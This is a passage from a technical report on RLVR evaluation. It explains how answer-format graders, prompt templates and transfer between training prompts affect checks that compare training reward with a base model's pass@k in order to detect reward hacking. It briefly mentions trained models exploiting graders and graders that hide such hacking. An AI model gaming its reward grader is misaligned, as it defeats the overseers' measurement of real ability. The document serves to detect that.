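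Harder prompts need a larger k. When the base model's success rate p is small and the grader can read only a fraction f of its correct answers, multiplying p by f has about the same effect as multiplying k by f. With f at 2%, 256 attempts are equivalent to about five attempts with readable answers. If the base model solves a prompt 1% of the time and the grader can read 10% of its correct answers, its measured pass@128 is 12%. It would be 72% if the grader could read all of them.

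f can be zero on some prompts even when its average across prompts is not. For example, if the stored answer is a fraction, the grader accepts only fractions, and the base model always writes decimals, then the base model's pass@k on that prompt is zero for every k. A single correct fraction during training then puts the reward on that prompt above the base model's pass@k.

### Format gains on the training task

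Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, measured both strict and tolerant scores on the task the model trained on. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K, with a reward that required the answer after four hash signs. On the 1,319 test problems, strict accuracy rose from 11.1% to 75.4%. Accuracy on the same responses rose only 4.6 points, from about 70.8% to 75.4%, under a tolerant grader that uses the last number in the response when it finds none after the hash signs. Before training, the strict grader therefore accepted roughly one correct answer in six.

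These figures establish an exceedance at k = 8. As with the 29 GSM8K problems above, putting an average success rate into the pass@k formula gives an upper bound on average pass@k. An average of 11.1% gives 61% at k = 8, so the base model's strict pass@8 was at most 61%, while the trained model scored 75.4% with a single attempt. Under tolerant grading, the exceedance would disappear if the base model gained just five points between one attempt and eight. The calculation uses test problems, but they come from the same collection as the training problems.

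Changing the reward confirmed that format caused most of the gain. When Chang and colleagues rewarded correct answers without requiring the hash signs, the average strict gain over three runs fell from 62.7 points to 7.3. The model already handled `\boxed{}` well, and using that format in both the prompt and the reward produced a gain of 6.9 points, compared with 69.1 for the hash signs. SmolLM2-1.7B, from another model family, initially had trouble with both formats and gained about 30 points with either one.

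Human annotators also read a sample of the responses without knowing which model had written them. By their labels, the Qwen model gained between 2.1 and 4.8 points in correct answers, depending on how the ambiguous responses are counted. The sample was small, with a 95% interval from −27 to +30 points. The labels confirm that the strict score overstated the improvement, but they can't show whether the model improved at all.

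With 256 samples per problem, the format effect almost disappeared, as the formula predicts when f is about one in six. Chang and colleagues measured the share of problems that each model solved at least once. After training, the Qwen model's share rose by only 3.3 points under one grader and fell by 0.5 points under another.

### Format first, reasoning later

Du and colleagues tracked the two kinds of improvement over time. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward that required a correct number inside answer tags or a box, and scored the results with strict and tolerant graders. Training on GSM8K raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.23 under the strict grader and 0.05 under the tolerant one. On MATH-500, a harder problem set not used in this training run, strict accuracy rose by 0.13 and tolerant accuracy by 0.03.

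Du and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates it into interpretable features. The features that training strengthened most were active on line breaks, arithmetic operators and the symbols around formulas. About 86% of this strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. When Du and colleagues boosted these features in the base model, it wrapped its answer correctly in 60.0% of responses instead of 9.2%, and its strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%. The trained model's strict accuracy was 17.5%, so boosting a few features was enough to reproduce the full gain in strict accuracy without training.

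Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, tolerant accuracy had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, and strict accuracy from 5.0% to 40.8%. The share of correct answers that the strict grader could read rose sixfold, from one in six to all of them, while the chance of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.36. Most of the eightfold rise in the strict score therefore came from better formatting, but the model also got better at solving the problems.

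Developers can test whether format explains a rise in training reward by plotting the reward next to the share of responses in the required form. If that share is already close to 100% and the reward keeps rising, format cannot explain the later rise.

The share of well-formatted responses is only a rough estimate of f, because f applies to correct answers alone. For the base model, multiplying the tolerant accuracy of 27.5% by the 9.2% of responses with a proper wrapper gives an expected strict accuracy of 2.5%, but the measured figure was 5.0%. Correct responses seem to have been better formatted than incorrect ones, although the evaluation was small and the 95% interval for the strict score runs from 2.3% to 10.5%. Dividing strict accuracy by tolerant accuracy estimates f directly, at about 18%.

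### The format share of benchmark gains

Lyu measured the effect in models that other groups had released, comparing base models with versions trained directly from them by reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics. The main tests were MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, multiple-choice benchmarks that cover subjects outside that training. Each model gave one answer per question, on up to 500 questions per benchmark.

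Lyu scored every response twice, once with "harness extractors" copied from public evaluation and training code, and once with Lyu's own tolerant grader, the "fixed extractor". Two of the harness extractors read only the last box, one reads a box first and then looks for a letter in the text, and one looks for a line beginning "Answer:". The fixed extractor accepts a letter in a box, alone on a line, or after "the answer is", "Answer:", "option" or "choice". It marks any other response wrong, whichever model wrote it.

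Each extractor gives a gain, which is the trained model's accuracy minus the base model's. The format share is then

format share = (harness gain − fixed gain) / harness gain

In the experiment that includes the running-speed question, the gain on 500 questions was 30.6 points with an extractor that reads only boxed answers and 9.8 points with the fixed extractor. The format share, the fraction of the gain that disappears with the fixed extractor, is 20.8/30.6, or 68%. To combine results, Lyu adds up the gains before dividing, so a case with almost no gain cannot dominate the total.

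Seven pairs of models entered the main study, and four of them showed a clear gain that the fixed extractor could read. Two of these start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one from Qwen2.5-7B and one from Mistral-7B, and all four trained versions come from the SimpleRL project. Across 46 comparisons, the average gain was 22.5 points with the harness extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor, so 82% of the gain was format. The share changed with the method:

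| What Lyu varied | Format share |
|---|---|
| Main result | 82% |
| Only the prompt that asks for a box | 79% |
| Only the prompt that adds no format request | 86% |
| Every readable comparison with a non-zero gain | 75% |
| Language models as readers, in place of the fixed extractor | 77% |
| Only the harness extractor that also reads letters in the text | 56% |

The 77% comes from an independent check on the fixed extractor. Two language models read 2,720 responses without seeing the correct answer or which model had written the response, and a third settled their disagreements. When the fixed extractor found an answer, the language models agreed with it 98.6% of the time. When it found none, they often found one, and those answers were correct more often when they came from the trained models. The sample is too small to show that the difference between 77% and 82% is real, and no human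 has checked the language models' readings.

Lyu found a very different result for one larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with the DAPO method. The format share was 2.1% over nine comparisons, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. When the prompt asked for a box, this base model used one in 99.2% of its responses, compared with 42.2% for the base models of the four smaller pairs, so it had little format left to learn. One pair is not enough to tell whether size, training method or the base model itself made the difference.

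The 82% does not transfer directly to a ceiling check, because it describes single answers on subjects outside the training domain, and a ceiling check uses many samples on the training prompts. On GSM8K and MATH-500, which are close to what these models trained on, both the base and the trained models boxed 96 to 97% of the answers that the fixed extractor could read, and extractors that read only boxes showed almost no format gain. Chang and colleagues found a large format gain on GSM8K because they required a form that their base model seldom produced. The effect depends on how often the base model already produces the required form, so developers have to measure it for their own combination of model, prompt and grader.

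### SimpleRL-Zoo's higher pass@k

Format may also explain part of a well-known result that seems to contradict the limit Yue and colleagues found. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models on about 8,000 math problems each, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They studied pass@k in Mistral-Small-24B. Averaged over AIME24, AMC23 and MATH500, the trained model's pass@1 rose above the base model's pass@8, so a ceiling check at k = 8 on these benchmarks would have flagged it. On AIME24 and AMC23, the trained model's pass@k was 13 to 30 points higher than the base model's for k up to 128. Zeng and colleagues take this as strong evidence that training does more than rerank answers the base model already gives.

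Answer format could have affected the results of this experiment. This model was prompted to put its final answer in a box, and Zeng and colleagues note that base models often fail to stop after answering. Their evaluation script builds on the public Qwen2.5-Math code. According to Lyu, the extractor in that code looks for a box, then for phrases such as "the answer is", and if it finds neither, takes the last number in the response. A missing box alone would therefore often not matter. But if the base model states the right answer and then keeps writing, the last number may be a different one.

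Lyu also tested this pair of models, with different prompts and shorter responses. The fixed extractor could read both models' outputs well enough in only eight of 24 comparisons. On MMLU, when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, the gain measured from the same responses was 40.4 points with an extractor that reads only boxes, 25.0 with the fixed extractor and 4.6 with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor.

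Format can explain only some of the effects of training. The base model scored 43.6% on MATH500 with greedy decoding, so the grader could read at least that share of its responses. Training also changed how the model reasons. On a set of olympiad problems, the share of responses with behaviours such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach rose from almost 0% to about 50%, as classified by GPT-4o. Moving the answer into a box would not cause that increase.

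Formatting could still matter on AIME24, where the base model averaged only 0.5% over 32 samples per problem. A gap that persists to k = 128 does not rule out formatting as a cause, since the earlier example with p at 1% and f at 10% also has a 60-point gap at that k. Some of the improvement is probably real, but how much is uncertain. Regrading the base model's saved responses with a more tolerant grader would show how much of the gap remains.

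### Rescoring stored responses

That control also takes less compute than any other for a ceiling check. Developers only need the saved full text of both models' responses, which they score with a strict and a tolerant grader. Lyu's main set of responses took 29.7 GPU-hours to generate, and all the scoring ran on a CPU. If training reward exceeds the base model's pass@k under the strict grader, but the trained model scores below the base model's pass@k under the tolerant grader, unreadable answers explain the excess.

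A tolerant grader can be a longer list of patterns or a language model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter model to decide whether a response matches the stored answer. On the MATH benchmark, it agreed with reference labels from a large language model 93.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for regular expressions. Human annotators agreed with the large model's labels in 97.5% of the cases they checked. The small model needs about 0.2 seconds per response on a laptop processor, so grading 64 responses to each of 2,000 prompts would take about seven hours.

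The main risk of a tolerant grader is that it also accepts wrong answers. Like lucky guesses, these errors add up over k attempts. If the grader accepts 1% of wrong answers, a base model that never solves a prompt will have a measured pass@64 of 47% and a pass@256 of 92%. The same error adds at most one percentage point to the trained model's single-attempt score. A tolerant grader can therefore raise the base model's pass@k enough to hide real hacking. Developers should read some of the accepted responses by hand, starting with prompts where only the tolerant grader marks any of the base model's answers correct.

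The grader also has to read both models' answers about equally well. In a pilot study, Lyu tried an extractor with looser patterns that accepted almost anything after an equals sign. On one pair's MMLU responses, it found an answer in 80.4% of the base model's and 99.8% of the trained model's. This gap made the trained model look better and lowered the format share from 88% to 55%.

The opposite error happened with a Llama-3.1-8B pair. Training had moved the model's answers away from the places the fixed extractor reads, so its measured score fell by 19 points. Among the responses the extractor could read, the trained model was slightly more accurate, at 75.5% compared with 73.8%. Reporting the share of readable responses for each model reveals both errors. Dropping the unreadable responses would be a poor solution, because a model could then raise its score by giving unreadable answers to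 the hard questions.

Some responses contain two different answers. Chang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write its answer after hash signs and tested it on MATH-500. In 67 of 500 responses, it put the correct value in a box and a wrong one after the hash signs. A grader that accepts a correct answer anywhere would credit all 67. A better rule credits a response only if it clearly settles on one answer, and marks responses with unresolved conflicts wrong for both models.

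The strict score has to use the answer format the model trained on. Before training, the same 7-billion-parameter model put an answer after the hash signs in 95% of its GSM8K responses when asked to. When Chang and colleagues trained it with boxes instead of hash signs, that figure fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs, and the model usually wrote a box. Testing such a model with hash signs would make it look worse than it is and could hide an exceedance.

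### Teaching the base model the format

Rescoring can only recover answers that the base model states. In Lyu's pilot study with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the fixed extractor found no answer in 45% of the base model's MMLU responses, compared with 24% of the trained model's. When it found one, the two models were about equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Developers have to generate new responses to see what the base model can do when it answers properly.

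Adding a few worked examples to the prompt is the simplest way to do this. In tests by Du and colleagues, it raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% the trained model reached without examples. On MATH-500, it raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%, so format explained less of the gain there. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B experiment by Chang and colleagues, a single example reduced the gap between strict and tolerant scores from 59.7 points to 13.2.

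This control requires a full new set of base-model samples, or 128,000 responses for pass@64 on 2,000 prompts. The examples may also teach the model how to approach the problems, so we can't attribute the whole increase to format. This is acceptable for a ceiling check, because the base model can still solve the problems without any change to its parameters. The trained model should keep its original prompt. When Du and colleagues also gave examples to the trained model, its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 61.4% to 45.0%. Changing the chat template, the fixed text around each prompt, can have a similar effect to adding examples.

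Another option is to measure pass@k on an early checkpoint from the same training run, taken once nearly all responses are in the required format. Many developers already save such checkpoints, so they only need to generate new samples. If the model later scores above this checkpoint's pass@k, learning the format does not fully explain the improvement. The checkpoint will also have learned a little about solving the problems, which raises its pass@k slightly. It may also have started to exploit the grader, so developers need to check its successful responses before using it as a baseline.

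Developers can also train a separate copy of the base model with a reward for format alone. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used this as a control for a method that rewards a model's confidence in its own answers. The control model received a reward of 1 whenever its response followed the required format, whether or not the answer was right. The confidence reward generally gave higher accuracy, which suggests that it taught the models more than where to put their answers. A short run can be enough for this control. At the batch size that Chang and colleagues used, 50 steps take 12,800 rollouts, a tenth of the samples needed to measure pass@64 on 2,000 prompts.

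Format training can also damage the model. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a reward for answer tags alone raised the share of correctly tagged responses from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the damage had occurred by step 20. This was a single run with a very small model, but the cause is clear. A wrong answer in tags earned as much reward as a right one, so the reward did nothing to preserve the model's ability to solve the problems. A baseline from such a model would be far too low and cause false alarms.

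Other ways of teaching the format carry similar risks. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on written solutions that ended in the required form, and its tolerant accuracy fell from about 70% to 55%. When Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to responses that broke the format, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed and the stronger Qwen-2.5-7B got worse later in training. Developers should measure tolerant accuracy before and after any format training. If it falls, they can stop the training earlier or use worked examples instead.

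## Prompts that keep the base model from answering

Regrading saved responses does not help if the base model never stated an answer. Some prompts lead it to extend the question, repeat itself until it runs out of tokens, or write unrelated text. These attempts score zero under any grader, so the measured pass@k is too low. Training can then raise the reward just by getting the model to answer.

### Why a base model may not answer

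A base model predicts how a text is likely to continue, and a correct answer is only one possible continuation of a question. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, point out that textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer to explain the mistake. A base model that does the same is imitating its training data well, so they argue that we can't treat its outputs as attempts to be correct.

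Chat templates can also cause difficulty because they mark the user's and the assistant's turns with special tokens that may be new to the base model. According to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish. *DUET* (2026), a method for allocating token budgets during reinforcement learning, trains the same checkpoint with the chat template that comes with it.

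A prompt's wording can also keep the model from answering. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that asked for the final answer in a box and showed the box with the word ANSWER inside. On 10,000 math questions, Qwen3-8B copied that placeholder in 43.8% of its responses, producing a correctly formatted box with no answer in it. Adding one trivial worked example ("What is 1+1?") almost eliminated the copying and raised accuracy from 22.1% to 33.7%.

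Repetition is another common failure. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found it in up to about 40% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses to MATH500 problems and 20% of the 7B version's, compared with about 2% for a small instruction-tuned Llama model. The study also used a language model to look for correct answers outside the answer box. The resulting accuracy was close to the rule-based grader's, so correct answers that the grader missed explained little of the improvement during training.

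### Six base models, three templates

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest measurement of the template's effect. They gave 500 questions from the MATH training set to six base models: three from the Qwen2.5 family, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base. Each model received the questions in the R1 template, in the Qwen-Math template and without a template. The R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons and answers inside marked tags. The Qwen-Math template uses chat tokens and asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer.

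GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each response tried to answer the question, whatever the answer's quality, or just continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered bare questions less often than any other model, while the Qwen2.5 models answered all of them.

Liu and colleagues also measured the accuracy of two of the Qwen models on five mathematics benchmarks, with greedy decoding and a limit of 3,000 tokens:

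| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2% | 26.5% | 50.6% |
| No template | 33.1% | 38.2% | 69.0% |

The 7B model solved almost none of the problems with the R1 template and more than a third with no template. Liu and colleagues suspect that its pretraining data included questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question the most familiar prompt. They did not have access to that data to confirm this.

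### One run, four verdicts

The choice of prompt can decide the outcome of a ceiling check. Suppose a training run has brought the 7B model to an average of 35% on these benchmarks, and treat the greedy scores above as the base model's average success rates. As in the GSM8K calculation above, the pass@k formula then gives an upper bound on average pass@8:

| Prompt for the base model | pass@1 | Upper bound on pass@8 | Does 35% raise an alarm? |
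|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 0.0% | under 1% | Yes, at k = 1 and k = 8 |
| Four worked examples | 23.8% | 89% | At k = 1, possibly at k = 8 |
| Qwen-Math template | 26.5% | 91% | At k = 1, possibly at k = 8 |
| No template | 38.2% | 98% | No, at any k |

Even pass@256 would be below 10% with the R1 template, so drawing more samples would not fix the baseline. Without a template, the base model does better in one attempt than the trained model.

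### Training repairs the damage

Liu and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model with each of the three templates on four question sets, ranging from 2,000 basic algebra problems to 57,000 varied ones. The starting scores differed widely between templates, but with a suitable question set the model reached an average of about 40% with every template. They conclude that the template destroys some of the model's ability and that reinforcement learning then rebuilds it.

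Training with the R1 template raised the score from 7.9% to about 40%, a gain of about 32 points. The base model scored 33.1% without a template, so about 25 of those points reflect ability it already had, and about seven are new.

Training had to do more than teach the model where to put an answer. With the R1 template, runs on narrow question sets levelled off at lower scores, which suggests that the model needed broad practice. With the Qwen-Math template, training on GSM8K's grade-school problems gave the best final result and nearly doubled accuracy on the harder benchmarks. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that training reinforced reasoning the model already had, because such easy problems could hardly have taught it competition mathematics.

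### Results for other prompts and models

Later work confirms that these Qwen models are unusually sensitive to their prompts. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with five prompts. Parsable responses are those from which the grader could extract an answer:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Parsable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
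| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo prompt | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The placeholder was "Lorem ipsum" text, the dummy Latin typesetters use to fill a page. If unparsable responses were scored as wrong, accuracy among the parsable ones was 63% with the default prompt and 82% with the placeholder, so the prompt changed the answers themselves. Other randomly chosen text did not always help. Asking the 7B model to solve the problem using Python raised its accuracy by 15.0 points, even though it could not run code.

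The effect is not limited to small models. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, evaluated Qwen2.5-32B without a template because this clearly beat the other prompts they tried. They ran three models trained from it by reinforcement learning with the templates their developers had specified. Their results allow a ceiling check at k = 8 with a favourable prompt for the base model:

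| Benchmark | Base pass@8 | DAPO pass@1 | Open-Reasoner-Zero pass@1 | SimpleRL-Zoo pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 46.9% | 50.6% | 41.9% | 27.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 27.9% | 32.9% | 33.3% | 10.2% |
| HMMT February 2025 | 10.0% | 13.8% | 20.9% | 5.4% |

The trained model exceeds the limit in five of the nine comparisons, so a poor base prompt cannot be the whole explanation. But each benchmark has only 30 problems and k is small, so chance could have produced several of the differences.

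Chat templates can also lower the scores of post-trained models. When Westerhoff and colleagues added each model's chat template without changing the wording of their prompt, accuracy fell on all six models they tested. The drop ranged from 0.5 points for Qwen3-8B to 39 points for Qwen3-32B, which fell from 40.0% to 1.0%. Their 50-token limit probably explains much of the largest drop, since Qwen3-32B tends to start reasoning and run out of tokens. The same model reached 51.4% with its chat template, its best result with any prompt, when they used different wording and presented a worked example as an earlier turn of the conversation.

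An unfamiliar template does not always hurt a base model's performance. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned counterparts at predicting decisions in games such as bargaining and negotiation. The base models predicted better about five times as often as their counterparts did, and this ratio hardly changed when both used a chat template that was new to the base models. Choosing a move from a short list requires much less of a model than writing out a solution, so this result may not carry over to mathematics.

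### The dispute over published starting scores

Poor prompts may have inflated some of the gains in the seven papers that Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed. The first, *Spurious Rewards*, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and gained 29.1 points from correct rewards and 21.4 points from random ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model, which would reduce the gains to 14.2 and 6.5 points. Against the 68.8% that Shao and colleagues obtained with placeholder text, the gains would be 9.7 and 2.0 points.

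The study of training on a single example, another of the seven, reports that this training raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500. The starting score is close to the 33.0% that Liu and colleagues measured with the Qwen-Math template. They measured 61.8% with no template, and starting from that score would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to 11.8.

Besides prompts, Chandak and colleagues blame answer formats and decoding settings, but describe their diagnosis of each paper as a guess. They concede that it is not entirely fair to compare a trained model without examples to a base model with examples in its prompt, but argue that improved reasoning should at least beat a prompt that requires no training.

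The criticism has two weaknesses. A better evaluation setup might have raised the trained models' scores too, and Chandak and colleagues did not rerun both models under one setup. The right baseline is also unclear. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives a score of 55.4% for the 7B model with worked examples, but on the full MATH test set, so this figure is not directly comparable with MATH-500 scores.

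*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, agrees that prompt sensitivity makes baselines from different papers hard to compare. It maintains that the main results hold across several prompts, and the abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* still reports the 21.4- and 29.1-point gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grader errors, considers the cause of the random-reward gains an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts.

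Memorisation complicates any baseline on MATH-500. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct final answer to 58.0% of these problems when shown the first 80% of the text. Its rate on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, was 0.0%. A bare question may therefore have an advantage partly because it resembles text the model has memorised. Memorised answers should count towards the base model's ceiling if the same prompts appear in training, because the trained model can earn reward from them too.

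### Choosing a prompt for the baseline

Developers can control for this cause by measuring the base model's pass@k with several prompts and using the best one for each dataset. These should include the training template, the bare question and a prompt with a few worked examples. The trained model is still run with the training template. If its reward exceeds the base model's pass@k under that template but not under the best prompt, the base model could already solve enough of the problems to match the reward, and the template was preventing it from doing so.

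No prompt is a safe default. For the 7B model, the four worked examples scored 11 points higher than the Qwen-Math template on MATH500 but 16 points lower on AMC, a harder set of competition problems. *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a boxed-answer prompt for Qwen base models and an R1-style prompt for Llama ones, with a stop sequence that ends the response after the answer. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) tested seven templates on its starting model before training and reported both single-sample accuracy and pass@8.

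A small pilot study can help developers choose a prompt. Testing five prompts on 200 problems with eight samples each takes 8,000 responses, compared with 128,000 for a full pass@64 measurement on 2,000 problems. Pass@8 is a better way to compare the prompts than the answering rate, because a model can answer every question and get them all wrong. Developers should also save the exact text that reaches the model. Shao and colleagues note that the Qwen2.5-Math chat template inserts a default system message if the user leaves it out, so the model may receive one the user didn't write.

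Choosing the best prompt separately for every problem biases the base model's pass@k upward. Suppose four templates work equally well, the base model succeeds 1% of the time with each, and a developer draws 64 samples per template. With any one template, about 47% of problems have at least one success. If the developer keeps the best template for each problem, a problem counts as solved when any of its 256 samples succeeds, which happens for about 92% of problems. The result is a pass@256, and it could hide a training reward that exceeds the base model's pass@64.

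Choosing one template for the whole dataset causes much less bias, because luck on individual problems mostly averages out. In the same example, picking the highest of the four templates' averages raises the limit by about one point with 2,000 problems, but by about nine points with 30.

Some problems may still need their own template, and the developer can then avoid the bias by splitting the samples. One half is used to choose a template for each problem, and pass@k is computed only from that template's samples in the other half. Luck in the first half can still lead to a poor choice, but it cannot inflate the estimate. On 100 flagged problems, choosing among four templates with 64 samples each takes 25,600 responses, and drawing 64 new samples per problem with the chosen template adds only 6,400.

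### Starting models that already know the template

This search is usually unnecessary if the starting model was instruction-tuned on the template used in training. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) starts from models of four sizes whose official templates differ by a few tokens. It uses each model's own template before and after reinforcement learning, because another size's template would add text the model was not tuned on.

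The drops that Westerhoff and colleagues measured are a reason to read a few dozen of the base model's responses first. If nearly all reach an answer within the token limit, the template is not keeping the baseline low.

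## Skills learned on some training prompts that solve others

A better prompt or grader only brings out answers that the base model could already give. Training can also teach the model to solve prompts that the base model fails under every template and grader. This can happen even if no early rollout on those prompts succeeds, because the model can apply skills it learns on other prompts.

### How a prompt without successes becomes solvable

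GRPO learns nothing from a prompt whose rollouts all fail. But all prompts share one set of parameters, so an update that improves the model's search through small graphs also changes its output on large ones. After enough updates, the model may produce its first correct rollout on a large graph, and from then on it can learn from that prompt directly. Base pass@k cannot reflect this because it measures each prompt separately, with fixed parameters.

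Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derive a formula for the carry-over in a simplified model, which first picks a strategy z from a fixed list and then writes an answer. Let π₀(z|x′) be the probability that the base model picks strategy z on a new prompt x′, and π(z|x′) the probability after some training. Then

π(z|x′) ∝ π₀(z|x′) × ∏ᵢ [π(z|xᵢ) / π₀(z|xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ)

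where the product runs over the training prompts xᵢ, and c(x′, xᵢ) measures how much the model's internal features for the two prompts overlap. The sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1.

Suppose there are two strategies, and training raises the better one from 20% to 80% on each of ten training prompts. Its odds on those prompts grow by a factor of 16. If each training prompt overlaps with the new prompt by 0.2, the odds on the new prompt grow by a factor of 16^(10 × 0.2), or 256. A base model that picked the better strategy 1% of the time on the new prompt would now pick it 72% of the time. If that strategy always leads to the right answer, the trained model solves the new prompt 72% of the time in a single attempt, which is above the base model's pass@64 of 47%.

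The formula describes prompts outside the training set, but it also roughly applies to a training prompt whose rollouts all fail, since that prompt contributes nothing to the updates. Carry-over can also reduce success on a new prompt if the training prompts favour a strategy that fails there.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 math problems. On several mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 rose but pass@1,024 fell. On BoxNet, a generated reasoning task outside the training data, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 rose from 34% to 51%. With an average pass@1 of 3.8%, the base model's average pass@2 can be at most 7.5%, so the trained model's pass@1 exceeded the base model's pass@2.

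They also compared the solution methods that the two models used on 240 questions. In 12.7% of its responses, the trained model used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. The base model may still be capable of using that method, because a method it uses in 5% of its responses has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

### Large graphs solved by practice on small ones

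*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) shows the whole process in a controlled task that uses star graphs, in which several branches run outward from a central node. The prompt lists the graph's connections and gives the central node and the end of one branch, and the model must write the path between them. A Degree-10-Path-10 graph has ten branches of length ten. The task needs no outside knowledge, and a program can generate graphs of any size.

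They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Degree-10-Path-10 graphs with four methods, three of them designed for tasks with rare rewards. Runs with all four ended with a success rate of zero:

- **Dr. GRPO**, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, had no successful rollouts to learn from.
- **VinePPO** estimates the value of each reasoning step by sampling continuations from before and after it. All the continuations failed, so no step looked better than another.
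- **Rewarding Progress** estimates the value of steps with a second model. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two second models that could often solve the hard graphs, and these gave a signal on about 50 to 60% of steps. The model in training still failed and often repeated characters or words until it ran out of space.
- **Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning** rewards the model for getting at least one of N attempts right. Failed attempts caused such large updates that training became unstable, and a stronger penalty for drifting from the base model stabilised it without producing any successes.

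The implementations themselves worked. On Degree-3-Path-3 graphs, which the base model solved about 20% of the time, all four methods succeeded.

Prakash and Buvanesh then changed only the training data and used plain Dr. GRPO:

| Training graphs, in equal parts | Result on Degree-10-Path-10 |
|---|---|
| Degree-10-Path-10 only | 0% |
| Degree-10-Path-10 and Degree-5-Path-5 | about 85% |
| Degree-5-Path-5 only | about 65% |
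| Degree-10-Path-10 and Degree-2-Path-5 | no improvement |
| Degree-10-Path-10 and Degree-5-Path-2 | no improvement |
| All four kinds | solved |

The model's written reasoning suggests why some easy graphs didn't help. When the mixture included two-branch graphs, the model often explored only two branches before answering, which is enough for a two-branch graph but rarely for one with ten. When the mixture included graphs with branches of length two, the model could look up their answers in the list of connections and never learned to back out of a wrong branch. In both cases, the training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half of the mixture. Degree-5-Path-5 graphs are small enough for the model to solve occasionally early in training, but solving them reliably takes the same search as solving the large ones.

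A ceiling check would flag the successful runs. Prakash and Buvanesh do not report a base pass@k for the hard graphs, but no rollout on them earned any reward when the model trained on them alone, so a baseline of 64 samples would probably also contain no successes. Any success on these graphs during training would then exceed the limit. A check that averages over all prompts would flag the runs too. In the mixture of all four kinds, a quarter of the prompts would have a limit of zero, so the average limit would be at most 75% even if the base model's pass@k were 100% on the others, and training reward on this mixture reached 1.0.

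The 65% result is the best evidence that these gains are legitimate. That model never trained on a Degree-10-Path-10 graph, so it could not have learned an exploit specific to them. Following a branch at random would succeed only 10% of the time. But the experiment covers one small model and one artificial task, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the same would happen in mathematics and programming.

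### A sudden jump after hundreds of steps near zero

Partial credit can also help a model make progress when every rollout fails. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions before. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours and reject all others. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

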